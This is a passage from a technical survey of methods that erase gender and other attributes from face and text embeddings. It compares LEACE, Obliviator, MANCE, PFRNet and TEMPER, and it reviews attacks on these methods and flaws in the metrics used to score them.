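The first equation is the LEACE condition for the private attribute S. The second requires the covariance between the embedding and the useful attribute U to stay unchanged. In the four-face example, smiling is independent of gender, so LEACE already meets both conditions and SPLINCE would give the same result.

Holstege and colleagues also prove that SPLINCE has no advantage over LEACE in one common case, when the recipient trains a new linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The classifier's predictions are then identical after either method, because both remove the same direction and differ only in how they arrange the remaining information, which a new classifier can undo. SPLINCE can help recipients who keep an existing classifier or train with regularisation. In text experiments with regularised classifiers,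 its advantage over LEACE grew with the correlation between the two labels.

The SPLINCE paper's only test on faces used raw CelebA pixels rather than embeddings. The test erased smiling and preserved glasses in 10,000 photos, selected so that the two usually went together. SPLINCE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for everyone else. This shows where in the image the method keeps information about glasses, but the test did not include an attack to recover smiling from the edited photos.

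### Obliviator

To stop a neural network from recovering an attribute, an eraser has to remove more than a difference in means. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents Obliviator, an eraser that uses a broader measure of dependence, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). HSIC relies on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two embeddings are. For gender, HSIC is high when people of the same gender have more similar embeddings than people of different genders.

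In the two-digit release, the covariance between the code and gender is zero, but HSIC detects their dependence by comparing similarities between pairs of people. Suppose two codes have a similarity of 1 if they are identical, 0.5 if they differ in one digit and 0.25 if they differ in both. Two people of the same gender have identical codes half the time and codes that differ in both digits the other half, so their average similarity is 0.625. Two people of different genders always have codes that differ in exactly one digit, so their similarity is 0.5.

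For n people, the estimate is

HSIC = (1/n²) · trace(KHLH)

where K is the table of similarities between embeddings, L is the same table for the private labels, and H subtracts the averages. With a suitable kernel, the true HSIC is zero only if the embedding and the attribute are independent, in which case no classifier of any kind can do better than guess.

Obliviator lowers HSIC gradually. Each round has two parts:

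1. A small neural network learns to transform the embeddings. Its training lowers their HSIC with the private attribute while keeping their HSIC high with the original embeddings, with the previous round's embeddings and, if labels exist, with the useful attribute.
2. The program looks for nonlinear functions of the new embeddings that vary strongly with the information to be kept and have no covariance with the private attribute. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

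Akbari and colleagues work in rounds because suppressing the private attribute conflicts with keeping the useful one, and a single optimisation would probably produce a poor compromise. After every round, they train several nonlinear classifiers on the resulting embeddings and plot the best accuracy on the private attribute against accuracy on the useful one. The plot shows how much accuracy on the useful attribute is lost with each further round.

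The Obliviator paper tests the method only on text. The experiments erased gender from embeddings of biographies while keeping profession, and erased race from embeddings of tweets while keeping either sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. Classifiers could still predict the erased attribute 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best competing methods were applied, but only at about chance after Obliviator.

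The loss of usefulness was substantial with embeddings from BERT, an older language model, but mild with those from DeepSeek, a larger model, when profession labels were available. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss partly reflects how a particular model entangles the two attributes. But a better model can't remove the part that comes from the correlation between the labels. Their test with skewed samples is consistent with this, since the loss grew as they strengthened the correlation between race and sentiment in the data.

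### MANCE

MANCE (manifold aware concept erasure) is based on the idea that real embeddings cluster near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full embedding space. Avitan and colleagues expect that moving an embedding off this surface will damage other traits, so they limit each edit to directions in which nearby real embeddings vary.

In each round, the program does the following for every embedding:

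1. It uses a neural network trained to predict the private attribute and calculates the gradient, the direction in which a small change would affect the prediction most.
2. It finds the nearest unedited embeddings and works out the main directions in which they differ from one another.
3. It keeps only the part of the gradient that lies in those directions, giving more weight to directions with more variation.
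4. It removes part of the embedding along the resulting direction, moving it by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.

The program runs for 60 rounds and trains a fresh network every eight rounds, because each edit may expose traces of the attribute that the old network missed. This is close to the adversarial loop described earlier, but the program moves the embeddings directly instead of training a network to transform them.

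The full version, MANCE++, starts with two quick edits, LEACE and then CovMatch. LEACE equalises the means of the two groups, but one group may still be more spread out than the other. CovMatch removes the two directions in which their spreads differ most.

### What happened to "Male", "Smiling" and "Young"

Avitan and colleagues also ran the main comparison of these methods on faces. They took CLIP embeddings of CelebA photos, 1,200 for training and 300 for testing, and erased each of the 40 attributes in turn. They then trained a new neural network on the edited embeddings and recorded how far its accuracy exceeded the floor, which is the accuracy of always giving the more common answer.

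Each method also had to limit the damage to other attributes. For every erased attribute, the researchers chose two sets of five control attributes, the five least correlated with it and the five most correlated. For "Male", the least correlated are narrow eyes, a blurry photo, straight hair, a receding hairline and pale skin. The most correlated are lipstick, heavy makeup, having no beard, "attractive" and a five o'clock shadow. Average accuracy on the controls could fall by at most 1, 3, 5 or 10 percentage points. Methods that work in rounds were scored on the round that left the least of the private attribute while staying within the limit.

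The table gives results, in percentage points above the floor, for a limit of 5 points. "None" means no round met the limit. IGBP, from *Shielded Representations* (2023), repeatedly trains a neural probe and moves each embedding to the probe's decision boundary. AmbCE++ is MANCE++ without the restriction to nearby variation.

| Method | Male, least correlated controls | Male, most correlated | Smiling, least correlated | Smiling, most correlated | Young, least correlated | Young, most correlated |
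|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 37.3 | 37.3 | 30.3 | 30.3 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| LEACE and CovMatch | 37.7 | 37.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| INLP | 36.3 | 36.3 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 11.0 | about 11 |
| IGBP | 33.7 | 33.0 | 16.0 | 17.3 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| Obliviator | 0.0 | none | 0.0 | none | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AmbCE++ | 0.0 | 37.3 | −0.3 | 25.3 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 37.3 | 0.0 | none | 0.0 | 0.3 |

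The linear methods barely hid gender. After LEACE, the network's accuracy on gender was still 37.3 points higher than it would be from always guessing the more common label. If about 60% of the 300 test photos have that label, the network was right about 97% of the time. The average margin after LEACE across all 40 attributes is only 6.4 points, which makes LEACE look much safer than it is for gender. Many of the attributes are rare, so always guessing "absent" is already hard to beat.

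Obliviator, AmbCE++ and MANCE++ removed "Male" completely when they had to spare the least correlated controls, even with a limit of 1 point. With the most correlated controls, no method removed it with a limit of 1, 3 or 5 points. Obliviator never met those limits, and MANCE++ left as much gender information as LEACE alone.

Correlation explains this failure, and a better eraser couldn't have passed this test either. "Male" and lipstick have a correlation of 0.80, so if about half the faces wear lipstick, the rates for men and women differ by roughly 81 percentage points. By the same calculation as for smiling and "Young" earlier, a release that reveals nothing about gender would then allow at most 66% accuracy on lipstick. The limit of 5 points on average allows a total loss of 25 points across the five controls. If a classifier recognised lipstick with more than 91% accuracy before the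 edit, the loss on lipstick alone would exceed that total, before counting any loss on makeup or beards. Anyone who could read lipstick perfectly could also guess gender for about 89% of the faces.

The test with the least correlated controls may instead be too easy to pass. After LEACE, which left "Male" and "Smiling" largely intact, the network did no better than guessing on any of the five control traits for "Male". It probably did little or no better than guessing before the edit either, since traits such as pale skin are rare. If so, a method could destroy the entire embedding and lose almost nothing on these controls. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that such a method would pass this test, which is why they report both sets of controls. The 0.0 for "Male" therefore shows that these methods can remove gender, but gives little information about what else they removed.

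"Young" gives better evidence of selective erasure. MANCE++ left the network's accuracy 0.3 points above the floor, even when it had to keep the average loss on the most correlated controls below 3 points. Those controls include "attractive", which classifiers can normally predict well. Obliviator did the same only with the limit at 5 points. For "Smiling", neither method met even the 5-point limit on the most correlated controls. Smiling has a correlation of 0.69 with high cheekbones and 0.53 with an open mouth, and PASS also had trouble with these three traits.

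Three features of the experiment may make the zeros look better than they are. The attacking network had 128 hidden units and trained for 200 steps, while the one MANCE++ trained against had 512 units and trained for 800. The attacker had only 1,200 embeddings to learn from, far fewer than someone with all of CelebA would have. The researchers also picked the best round using the same 300 test photos they used to report the result, which favours methods with many rounds over LEACE, which has one. The small sample may also have hurt LEACE, because 1,200 photos give only a rough estimate of the covariances among 768 embedding dimensions.

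Belrose and colleagues conjectured that blocking every nonlinear classifier without damaging other information is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated, since an embedding could in principle contain an attribute in encrypted form. The results for "Young" show that an eraser can block one modest network with little damage to other traits, which is a much weaker claim than blocking every nonlinear classifier.

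### The conditional autoencoder

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a simpler design. An encoder turns the embedding x into a new list of numbers z, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z and the private label c. Training minimises

average of ‖x − decoder(z, c)‖² + λ · HSIC(z, c)

The decoder receives the gender label separately, so z doesn't need to contain it. The first term rewards keeping all other information in z, and the second penalises any dependence of z on gender. After training, the protector releases only z. It computes z from the embedding alone, so it doesn't need gender labels for new people.

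Obliviator also measures preservation with HSIC, which Simai and colleagues consider a mistake. Both HSIC and mutual information can show whether two variables are independent, but a variable that maximizes HSIC with another doesn't necessarily retain the most information about it. A high HSIC may only mean that the new embeddings suit the chosen kernel. Reconstructing the original embeddings from the new ones tests more directly whether the information is still there.

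Their guarantee depends on four assumptions:

- The embedding is determined by gender and a second factor u, which stands for everything else about the face.
- Different combinations of gender and u always give different embeddings.
- The factor u is independent of gender.
- After training, the decoder rebuilds every embedding perfectly, and z is completely independent of gender.

Under these assumptions, z retains H(X|C) nats about the original embedding, the most that any release independent of gender can retain. The reasoning takes one line. Since the embedding determines gender,

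I(X;Z) = I(C;Z) + I(X;Z|C) = 0 + H(X|C) − H(X|Z,C) = H(X|C)

The zero comes from independence, and the last term disappears because z and the label together determine the embedding. This upper bound is the same as the earlier one for whole photos.

The theorem assumes privacy and proves that the release is as informative as possible. It doesn't show that training will make z independent of gender, and Simai and colleagues say that it covers the ideal outcome, not the training process.

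The independence of u from gender is also doubtful for faces. Beards, lipstick and makeup belong to "everything else" and are strongly correlated with gender. If u includes them, z can't both preserve u fully and hide gender. Simai and colleagues recognise this conflict. In their simulation, a small dependence between u and gender did only a little harm, but a correlation of 0.80 is not small.

The autoencoder experiments all used language models. On BERT's embeddings of biographies, the autoencoder, which used no profession labels, reduced a gender classifier's accuracy to about 56%, close to chance, while a profession classifier still scored about 74%. At the same gender accuracy, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 61% with profession labels and 56% without them. On LLaMA's embeddings, the autoencoder kept profession accuracy at about 81%, but gender accuracy was around 63%, so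 the erasure was less complete.

### What each method requires

These methods don't retrain the face network, but they all need private-attribute labels for the people whose embeddings are used to fit the eraser. They differ in their other requirements and in how thoroughly researchers have tested them on faces.

| Method | Useful labels for fitting | What the protector has to do | Tests on face images |
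|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Not needed | Train up to dozens of linear classifiers | CelebA, by Avitan and colleagues |
| LEACE | Not needed | Calculate means and covariances once | CelebA, by Avitan and colleagues and He and colleagues |
| SPLINCE | Required | Calculate means and covariances once | A visual demonstration on CelebA pixels |
| Obliviator | Optional | Train a new network in every round | CelebA, by Avitan and colleagues; its own paper uses text |
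| MANCE | Not needed | Train networks repeatedly and keep the unedited embeddings | CelebA, in its own paper |
| Conditional autoencoder | Not needed | Train one encoder and one decoder | None; text only |

A protector who uses a method with many rounds also has to decide when to stop, which requires labels for at least some of the traits worth keeping. Even after fitting, MANCE must look up the nearest unedited embeddings for every new face. In a timing test on text embeddings, Avitan and colleagues needed 3.7 seconds to fit and apply LEACE, 24 seconds for Obliviator, 287 for INLP and 475 for MANCE++.

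INLP, LEACE, SPLINCE and MANCE return an embedding of the same length as the original, so recipients' existing software can still read it, although the software may be less accurate. Obliviator can change the length, and the autoencoder's z has its own coordinates, so recipients of either have to train new classifiers. A protector using the autoencoder could avoid this by decoding everybody's z with the same gender label. The resulting embeddings would be in the original format and would reveal no more about gender than z does, because they are computed only from z and a constant.

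## Hiding gender while keeping a face recognisable

Face-recognition systems that store embeddings as templates need to preserve identity. Methods for this purpose convert existing embeddings into new templates intended to match the same person without revealing gender or ethnicity. The best method, from November 2026, brought gender prediction close to chance in its main test, but missed about one in six genuine matches at that setting.

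The system accepts two templates as a match when their cosine similarity exceeds a chosen threshold. The true match rate is the share of same-person pairs it accepts, and the false match rate is the share of different-person pairs it accepts. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

Many papers report only the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. Real systems use much stricter thresholds, where hiding gender can harm recognition more. *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2021) reports errors at both kinds of threshold for PFRNet, a method described below, on the LFW face dataset. The equal error rate rose from 0.80% to 1.38%, while missed matches at the strictest threshold rose from 3.6% to 7.1%.

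### Why identity is harder to keep than a smile

A smile is a weak clue to a person's gender, but gender helps a face matcher tell people apart. If a population has equal numbers of men and women, half of all pairs of strangers differ in gender, and a matcher that always identifies gender correctly can reject all of those pairs.

In real faces, many features that indicate gender also help identify the person, so removing them loses more than a single yes-or-no fact. If everything else the matcher measures were unrelated to gender, hiding gender would only double the false match rate at a given threshold, which is a fairly small loss.

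Öztürk and colleagues conclude that removing gender must reduce verification accuracy, because identity determines gender. In practice, though, an attacker doesn't know everyone's gender. If each person's template were a random number, the system could match people perfectly, and an attacker would learn nothing about the gender of someone they had never come across. The difficulty is computing something like that number from any new photo.

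An attacker who already has a labelled template of the target can match it to the protected template and learn the gender from the label. No method that keeps faces recognisable prevents this, so Öztürk and colleagues test only attackers whose labelled templates are of other people.

### Dropping the most revealing components

Incremental Variable Elimination (IVE), from 2019, deletes components from the embedding. It trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict gender, ranks the components by how much they contribute to the trees' predictions, and removes a fixed number of the highest-ranked ones. It then retrains the trees on the remaining components and repeats the process.

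On ColorFeret, a set of portrait photos, the method's developers reported that the accuracy of gender prediction fell from 94.8% to 77.9%, while the equal error rate for face recognition rose from 3.1% to 3.8%. Gender was still fairly easy to predict.

*Multi-IVE* (2023) extends the method to several attributes at once. As Rot, Terhörst and colleagues explain in *ASPECD*, Multi-IVE first converts the embeddings to uncorrelated coordinates, for example by principal component analysis (PCA). It then sets to zero the coordinates that best predict the chosen attributes and converts the result back, so the embeddings keep their original format.

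The Multi-IVE study also tried deleting components in random order. Öztürk and colleagues note that for ordinary embedding components, random deletion removed as much attribute information as deleting them by rank. Much of the privacy apparently came from making the template smaller, which doesn't require gender labels.

### Splitting identity from gender

*Learning privacy enhancing face representations through feature disentanglement* (2020) introduced PFRNet, which tries to separate identity from gender in face embeddings. Two encoders turn each embedding into an identity part and a gender part, and a decoder rebuilds the embedding from both. The system uses only the identity part for matching.

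To keep gender out of the identity part z, training compares the statistical moments of men and women. For each order α, it penalises

‖average of z^α for men − average of z^α for women‖

where the power applies to each number in z separately. Order 1 compares the averages, as LEACE does, and order 2 also takes account of the spread. Öztürk and colleagues could match only the first four orders reliably in their own version, because higher powers made training unstable.

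Matching the moments of every order would still not be enough to hide gender, because these moments describe each number separately. They would all match in the earlier two-digit release, even though that release reveals gender completely.

ASPECD, published in 2024, extends the idea to attributes with more than two values by matching the moments of every pair of groups. A second loss pushes the groups apart in the attribute part, which concentrates the attribute information there. Rot and colleagues then replace everybody's attribute part with the same average and decode it together with the identity part. The decoded embedding has the original length and closely resembles an ordinary one, so a system can compare embeddings of people who chose to hide different attributes. To hide both gender and ethnicity, ASPECD runs a separate module for each, one after the other.

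The Protected Attribute Suppression System (2021) uses adversarial training instead. It passes finished embeddings through one small layer and trains that layer against several gender classifiers at once, while using an identity classifier to keep people distinguishable. It retrains the gender classifiers one at a time, so the others still penalise the directions in which gender was previously visible. This makes it harder for the layer to move gender information back there.

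### An attack that uses the matcher

PFRNet's developers reported that gender accuracy on CelebA fell from 98.2% to 56.5%. Osorio-Roig and colleagues doubted that a method could hide gender so well and still match faces almost as accurately. Recognition systems tend to give two strangers a higher similarity if they share a gender, and a method that preserves the similarities is likely to preserve this tendency too. Their attack goes like this:

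1. The attacker collects face photos of other people with known gender and runs them through the protection method.
2. The attacker compares a stolen template with all of these protected templates, using the system's own comparison rule.
3. The attacker takes the closest matches, for example the ten most similar men and the ten most similar women, and picks the gender with the higher average similarity.

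The attacker must be able to run the protection but doesn't need to know how it works. Osorio-Roig and colleagues tested the attack on PFRNet and on PE-MIU, which cuts each embedding into blocks and shuffles them. In every test, the attacker's photos and the stolen templates came from different datasets with equal numbers of men and women, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the best result for four ordinary classifiers and for the different versions of the attack.

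| Protection | Attacker's photos | Stolen templates | Best ordinary classifier | Matching attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFRNet | LFW | Adience | 79.7% | 83.7% |
| PFRNet | Adience | CelebA | 63.2% | 82.2% |
| PFRNet | Adience | LFW | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| PFRNet | CelebA | Adience | 86.0% | 72.9% |
| PE-MIU | LFW | Adience | 64.1% | 90.8% |
| PE-MIU | Adience | LFW | 63.1% | 89.0% |

For PFRNet, an ordinary classifier was often enough to recover gender, and in one case it beat the attack by 13 points. The attack made far more difference for PE-MIU, which shuffles blocks of the template. An ordinary classifier relies on each position in the template having the same meaning for everyone, and shuffling destroys that. The matcher has to realign the blocks to recognise anyone, so an attacker who uses the matcher does not have to realign them separately.

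It may also be possible to reconstruct the face after shuffling. In *Reversing Deep Face Embeddings with Probable Privacy Protection*, Osorio-Roig, Gerlitz and colleagues (2023) gave PE-MIU templates to a network that reconstructs faces from ordinary embeddings. They counted a reconstruction as successful if a recognition system matched it to the original person at a false match rate of 0.1%.

When ArcFace embeddings were cut into four blocks and shuffled, 19.2% of the reconstructions succeeded. With 32 blocks, 0.1% did, and gender classifiers did no better than chance on the reconstructed faces. The headline figure of about 98% comes from much milder shuffling, such as moving four of 16 blocks. However, these attackers did not try to undo the shuffling. Four blocks have only 24 possible orders, so an attacker could try them all, and anyone who knows the random seed can restore the original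 order.

Methods that alter photos instead of embeddings have a similar weakness. *PrivacyProber* (Rot, Peer and Štruc, 2022) tried to restore suppressed attributes in protected images from three datasets. It recovered a considerable amount of the suppressed information from every method tested, though some methods resisted recovery much better than others.

One response is to encrypt the whole template. Homomorphic encryption, which the 2021 attack paper discusses, lets a system compare templates without decrypting them. A thief who has only the encrypted templates can't calculate the similarities that the attack needs. But anyone with the private key can decrypt the templates and read every attribute, so encryption doesn't help if the key holder is the one who shouldn't learn people's gender.

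### VLEED, the first version

Öztürk and colleagues posted the first version of their method in April 2026 under the name VLEED. It splits the embedding in two, as PFRNet does, but replaces the moments with an auxiliary classifier that predicts gender from the identity part. Training makes this classifier's predictions as uncertain as possible, and a weight λ sets how strongly privacy counts.

They trained all the methods on VGGFace2, which has 3.1 million photos of 8,631 people, and tested them on other datasets. They then trained new attackers on the transformed VGGFace2 embeddings. The table shows results for hiding gender on IJB-C, a benchmark of 3,531 people, at a false match rate of 0.1%. The deep network had four hidden layers. Always guessing "male" would be right 63.0% of the time.

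| Method | True match rate | Gender, logistic regression | Gender, deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 88.7% | 94.3% |
| INLP | 85.2% | 60.6% | 94.3% |
| IVE, 400 of 512 components removed | 74.7% | 63.0% | 91.6% |
| IVE, 450 removed | 64.9% | 59.5% | 86.7% |
| IVE, 500 removed | 17.2% | 62.6% | 63.2% |
| PFRNet (λ = 1) | 28.9% | 61.0% | 83.1% |
| VLEED (λ = 1) | 45.5% | 83.6% | 92.6% |
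| VLEED (λ = 10) | 38.7% | 76.2% | 83.7% |
| VLEED (λ = 1,000) | 4.9% | 72.2% | 73.3% |

None of these settings both hid gender from the deep network and kept the templates useful. VLEED at its strongest setting missed 95% of genuine matches and still leaked gender. IVE, although seven years old, hid gender better with 450 components removed than VLEED did at λ = 1, and kept the templates more useful.

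At strong privacy settings, VLEED made all the face templates point in nearly the same direction. The cosine similarity threshold at which false and missed matches were equally common rose from 0.21 without the privacy term to 0.99 at λ = 10. Placing the templates this close together makes gender harder to infer, but also makes people harder to tell apart.

Ethnicity was easier to hide. At λ = 10, the deep network's accuracy on four ethnic groups fell from 84.2% to 69.3%, about the same as guessing (69.0%), but the true match rate was only 33.9%. PFRNet, with ASPECD's moment loss for several groups, kept the true match rate at 78.8% and reduced the deep network's accuracy to about 78%. Öztürk and colleagues warn that ethnicity labels are coarse and subjective, so a classifier may fail partly because the labels don't correspond to what the embedding encodes.

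### TEMPER, the redesign

The November version, TEMPER, is much simpler once training is over. It multiplies the embedding x by a matrix W, adds a vector b and scales the result to length 1:

r(x) = (Wx + b) / ‖Wx + b‖

The matrix reduces the 512 numbers to a much shorter list, in some tests only 22. It starts from the leading principal components, the directions in which embeddings vary most, so the templates can already tell people apart before privacy training begins. Several parts of the training address the failures of earlier methods:

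- **Balanced batches.** Each batch has equally many people from each group, so a classifier that has learned nothing should give equal probabilities. Maximising its uncertainty therefore pushes it towards the right answer.
- **Rescaled inputs.** The program standardises the templates before the auxiliary classifier sees them. Squeezing them together no longer fools it.
- **Old templates.** The classifier also trains on templates from earlier steps, which is meant to stop gender from moving back to directions the classifier has forgotten.
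- **A relational term.** Training penalises changes in the similarity between two photos of the same person.

Öztürk and colleagues also made the comparison stricter. They tested ten earlier methods against four kinds of attacker and measured leakage as the balanced accuracy of the strongest, so defeating only the weaker attackers does not improve a method's score. Chance accuracy is 50% for gender and 25% for the four ethnic groups.

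Without protection, the strongest attacker reached 96.0% on gender and 90.0% on ethnicity. The unprotected system accepted 97.7% of genuine pairs on IJB-C at a false match rate of 0.1%. With gender leakage held to at most 52.5%, TEMPER accepted 82.4% of genuine pairs, and the best earlier method accepted 76.7%. For ethnicity, one variant from tests of individual components accepted 87.6% of genuine pairs with leakage of 28.8%.

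Several older methods did far worse than their original papers suggested. PFRNet's gender leakage stayed at or above 92.9% whenever it accepted at least 1% of genuine pairs, and the Protected Attribute Suppression System's stayed at or above 91.0%. Öztürk and colleagues trained these versions themselves, so the original developers might have obtained better results. However, templates supplied by PFRNet's developers had already shown substantial leakage in the 2021 tests.

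Most of TEMPER's privacy comes from shortening the template. Keeping only the first 22 principal components, without gender labels or an adversary, reduced gender leakage from 96.0% to 58.4%. TEMPER's training reduced it further, to 52.2%. With a 256-number template, leakage was at least 95.5% however heavily training weighted privacy. At almost every leakage level tested, shortening alone kept more genuine matches than at least seven of the ten earlier methods.

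A likely explanation is that gender is spread thinly over hundreds of numbers, in patterns that a deep network can combine. The deep network still classified gender with 91.6% accuracy after IVE had removed 400 components, which fits this explanation. Shortening the template breaks up those patterns, but it also discards identity details unrelated to gender. That may be why TEMPER's missed matches rose from 2.3% to 17.6%, more than hiding one binary attribute would seem to require.

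The relational term limited the loss the most. In one setting for gender, it raised the true match rate from 70.9% to 84.0% and also slightly reduced leakage. The store of old templates made little difference.

Accepting slightly more gender leakage can preserve many more genuine matches. At 57.0% gender leakage, TEMPER missed 4.5% of genuine matches for men and 7.8% for women. Compared with unprotected templates, false matches were more evenly distributed between the genders, but missed matches were more common for both.

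The near-chance results depend partly on where the attacker's training data comes from. In the main test, attackers trained on VGGFace2 and then predicted attributes in a different dataset. When Öztürk and colleagues instead trained attackers on half the people in a test dataset and tested them on the other half, ethnicity leakage rose above the near-chance limit for every TEMPER setting they tried. An insider with labelled templates from the same system would have this advantage.

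## How suppression and usefulness are scored

An evaluation of suppression has to measure how well an attacker can predict the private attribute and how well a recipient can predict the useful ones. Researchers often combine the two measurements into a single score to rank methods. The choice of formula strongly affects the ranking, and some formulas give a good score to a release that reveals gender completely or to one that contains no information.

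### Accuracy needs a baseline

The simplest scores compare an attacker's accuracy before and after protection. Kaushik and colleagues use two of them. If A is the accuracy on the original data and A′ the accuracy on the protected data, then

privacy gain = (1 − A′) − (1 − A) = A − A′

suppression rate = (A − A′) / A

Neither formula corrects for guessing, so a low suppression rate can mean nearly complete suppression. When PASS reduced accuracy on "Male" from 98.9% to 61.3%, the suppression rate was 38.0%. Perfect suppression would have given only 39.9%, because always answering "not male" is right for 59.4% of the faces. For "Young", where the more common answer is right for 75.2% of the faces, perfect suppression would give 14.4%.

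The highest possible privacy gain is 1, which requires accuracy to fall from 100% to zero. Kaushik and colleagues came close to 1 in some tests and suspected that their unbalanced datasets were responsible. A classifier could, for example, keep giving an answer that is rare in the test data, which would make it wrong about almost everyone, whatever the embeddings contained.

Balancing the classes makes the suppression rate easier to interpret. *Unsupervised Enhancement of Soft-biometric Privacy with Negative Face Recognition* (Terhörst, Huber and colleagues, 2020) proposes storing templates made of random features that a person does not have. It reports suppression rates of up to 36% with no loss of recognition on photos taken in uncontrolled conditions. The test labels are balanced, so complete suppression of an attribute with two values would give a rate of at most 50%. *Privacy Evaluation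 Protocols for the Evaluation of Soft-Biometric Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Terhörst, Huber and colleagues, 2020) recommends balanced accuracy for the same reason.

### An attacker who is almost always wrong

Very low accuracy can mean that the private attribute is still fully readable. In *Anonymizing k-Facial Attributes via Adversarial Perturbations*, Chhabra, Singh and colleagues (2018) add a faint pattern to each photo, adjusting it over 10,000 steps so that a classifier gets chosen attributes wrong while the picture changes as little as possible.

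The test on CelebA targeted gender, smiling and "Attractive" together. The table shows how often the classifier was right for faces with each label. The last column shows how often it would be right if an attacker reversed its answers.

| True label | Before | After | After, with answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 87.70% | 3.89% | 96.11% |
| Not male | 80.36% | 0% | 100% |
| Smiling | 64.59% | 0.02% | 99.98% |
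| Not smiling | 75.34% | 0.10% | 99.90% |
| Attractive | 89.31% | 0.28% | 99.72% |
| Not attractive | 71.59% | 0.41% | 99.59% |

The fall from 89.31% to 0.28%, which Chhabra and colleagues present as evidence that the method works, does not stop an attacker from recovering the attribute. An attacker only has to run a few altered photos of known people through the classifier to notice that its answers are backwards, and can then reverse them. The reversed answers are more accurate than the original ones because the researchers altered only photos that the classifier had judged correctly.

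An attacker could also try a different classifier. Chhabra and colleagues tested attribute suppression on the same network they had used to design the patterns. Terhörst and colleagues argue in their paper on negative templates that noise trained against one network does not generalise to others.

Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026), in *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, allow for reversed answers when they measure how well gender can be read from embeddings of voices, eye movements, typing and walking. Their score is

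max(accuracy, 1 − accuracy)

An accuracy of 0.28% on a two-class attribute counts as 99.72%, because an attacker could reverse every answer. The 50% baseline for guessing is correct only when the classes are balanced. On CelebA, an attacker who always answered "not male" would score 59.4% and appear to have learned something about gender.

### Normalized Accuracy Gain

Normalized Accuracy Gain (NAG), the score from the 2024 MaSS paper used in earlier sections, takes guessing as its baseline. Write A_guess for the accuracy of guessing, A_orig for the accuracy on the original data, and A′ for the accuracy on the protected data. Then

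NAG = max(0, (A′ − A_guess) / (A_orig − A_guess))

For PASS on CelebA, this gives

- "Male": (61.3 − 59.4) / (98.9 − 59.4) = 1.9 / 39.5, or about 5%
- "Young": (85.2 − 75.2) / (87.9 − 75.2) = 10.0 / 12.7, or about 79%

The rescaling magnifies small differences in accuracy for some attributes. One percentage point of accuracy equals 2.5 points of NAG for "Male" but 7.9 for "Young", because a classifier can beat guessing by only 12.7 points on "Young". Chen and colleagues held out about a fifth of CelebA, roughly 40,000 photos, for testing. At that size, the standard error of the accuracy on "Young" is just under 0.2 points, or about 1.4 points of NAG. The ±0.8 they report for this NAG covers differences between three training runs, not the choice of test photos.

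NAG treats every accuracy below the baseline as zero. The MaSS paper calls all such accuracies "equally effective" and takes them as complete suppression of the attribute. By that standard, the reversed answers in the 2018 experiment would count as perfect privacy. The cut-off does little harm if the accuracy comes from a retrained attacker, because a classifier trained on the altered photos would learn the reversed pattern. But the MaSS paper's main tests used the jointly trained adversary.

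### One score for privacy and usefulness

The combined score for PASS, mNAG, subtracts the average NAG of the private attributes from that of the useful ones, including those whose labels were hidden during training. The published scores follow this description, not the printed formula with its swapped letters. For PASS and GAP on CelebA, the calculations are

- PASS: (98.3 + 78.6 + 58.1 + 67.0 + 86.7) / 5 − 4.9 = 72.8
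- GAP: (75.9 + 45.4 + 77.6 + 61.1 + 75.6) / 5 − 83.0 = −15.9

The published figure for PASS is 72.9, and the difference comes from rounding.

mNAG is zero both when the original photos are released, which gives every attribute a NAG of 100%, and when nothing is released, which gives every attribute a NAG of 0%. It is also zero if a protector publishes a random 83% of the photos unaltered and withholds the rest, because every attribute then has a NAG of 83%. GAP leaked the same amount about gender but kept only 67% of the advantage on the useful attributes, so it did worse than publishing a random share of the photos. ALR, BDQ, PPDAR and MaSS also scored below zero on CelebA.

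Two releases with nearly the same mNAG can have very different NAGs. The table lists the NAGs for two methods on the voice recordings, where gender was the private attribute.

| Method | Gender | Spoken digit | Accent | Age | Identity | mNAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 13.3% | 21.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.4% | −7.1% |
| MaSS | 88.9% | 99.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 81.1% | −7.2% |

MaSS's output was usable for recognising digits, but GAP's was not. GAP hid gender better, although it also leaked some information.

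The score also depends on which attributes the researchers count. In a comparison with SPAct, Chen and colleagues left out the three hidden useful attributes, and PASS's mNAG rose from 72.9% to 83.6%, even though the NAGs for "Male", "Smiling" and "Young" were the same in both comparisons. Counting only "Smiling" would have given 93.4%. mNAGs are therefore hard to compare between experiments that use different attributes.

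Some mistakes affect the average far more than others. PASS lost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy on "Young" and 14.1 on open mouths, which correspond to losses of 21 and 33 points in NAG. Each mistake about age therefore lowers the average more than three times as much as a mistake about a mouth, only because most of the people in CelebA look young.

mNAG weights leakage and usefulness equally. A method that kept all five useful attributes perfectly and leaked 27.1% on gender would tie with PASS, even though an attacker would correctly identify the gender of 70% of the faces, compared with 61% for PASS. The extra usefulness might justify the extra leakage for an app that needs accurate labels, but not for people who could be harmed if their gender became known, and mNAG doesn't account for this difference.

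### Leakage that doesn't change the best guess

NAG can be zero even when the release contains information about the private attribute. In the earlier population of 1,000 faces, publishing only the smile label leaves the attacker's accuracy on gender at 60%, because "woman" is still the best guess for every face, so the NAG for gender is 0%. Since the useful attribute survives perfectly, mNAG is 100%.

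AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does detect this leakage. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 1 means its scores separate the two groups completely.

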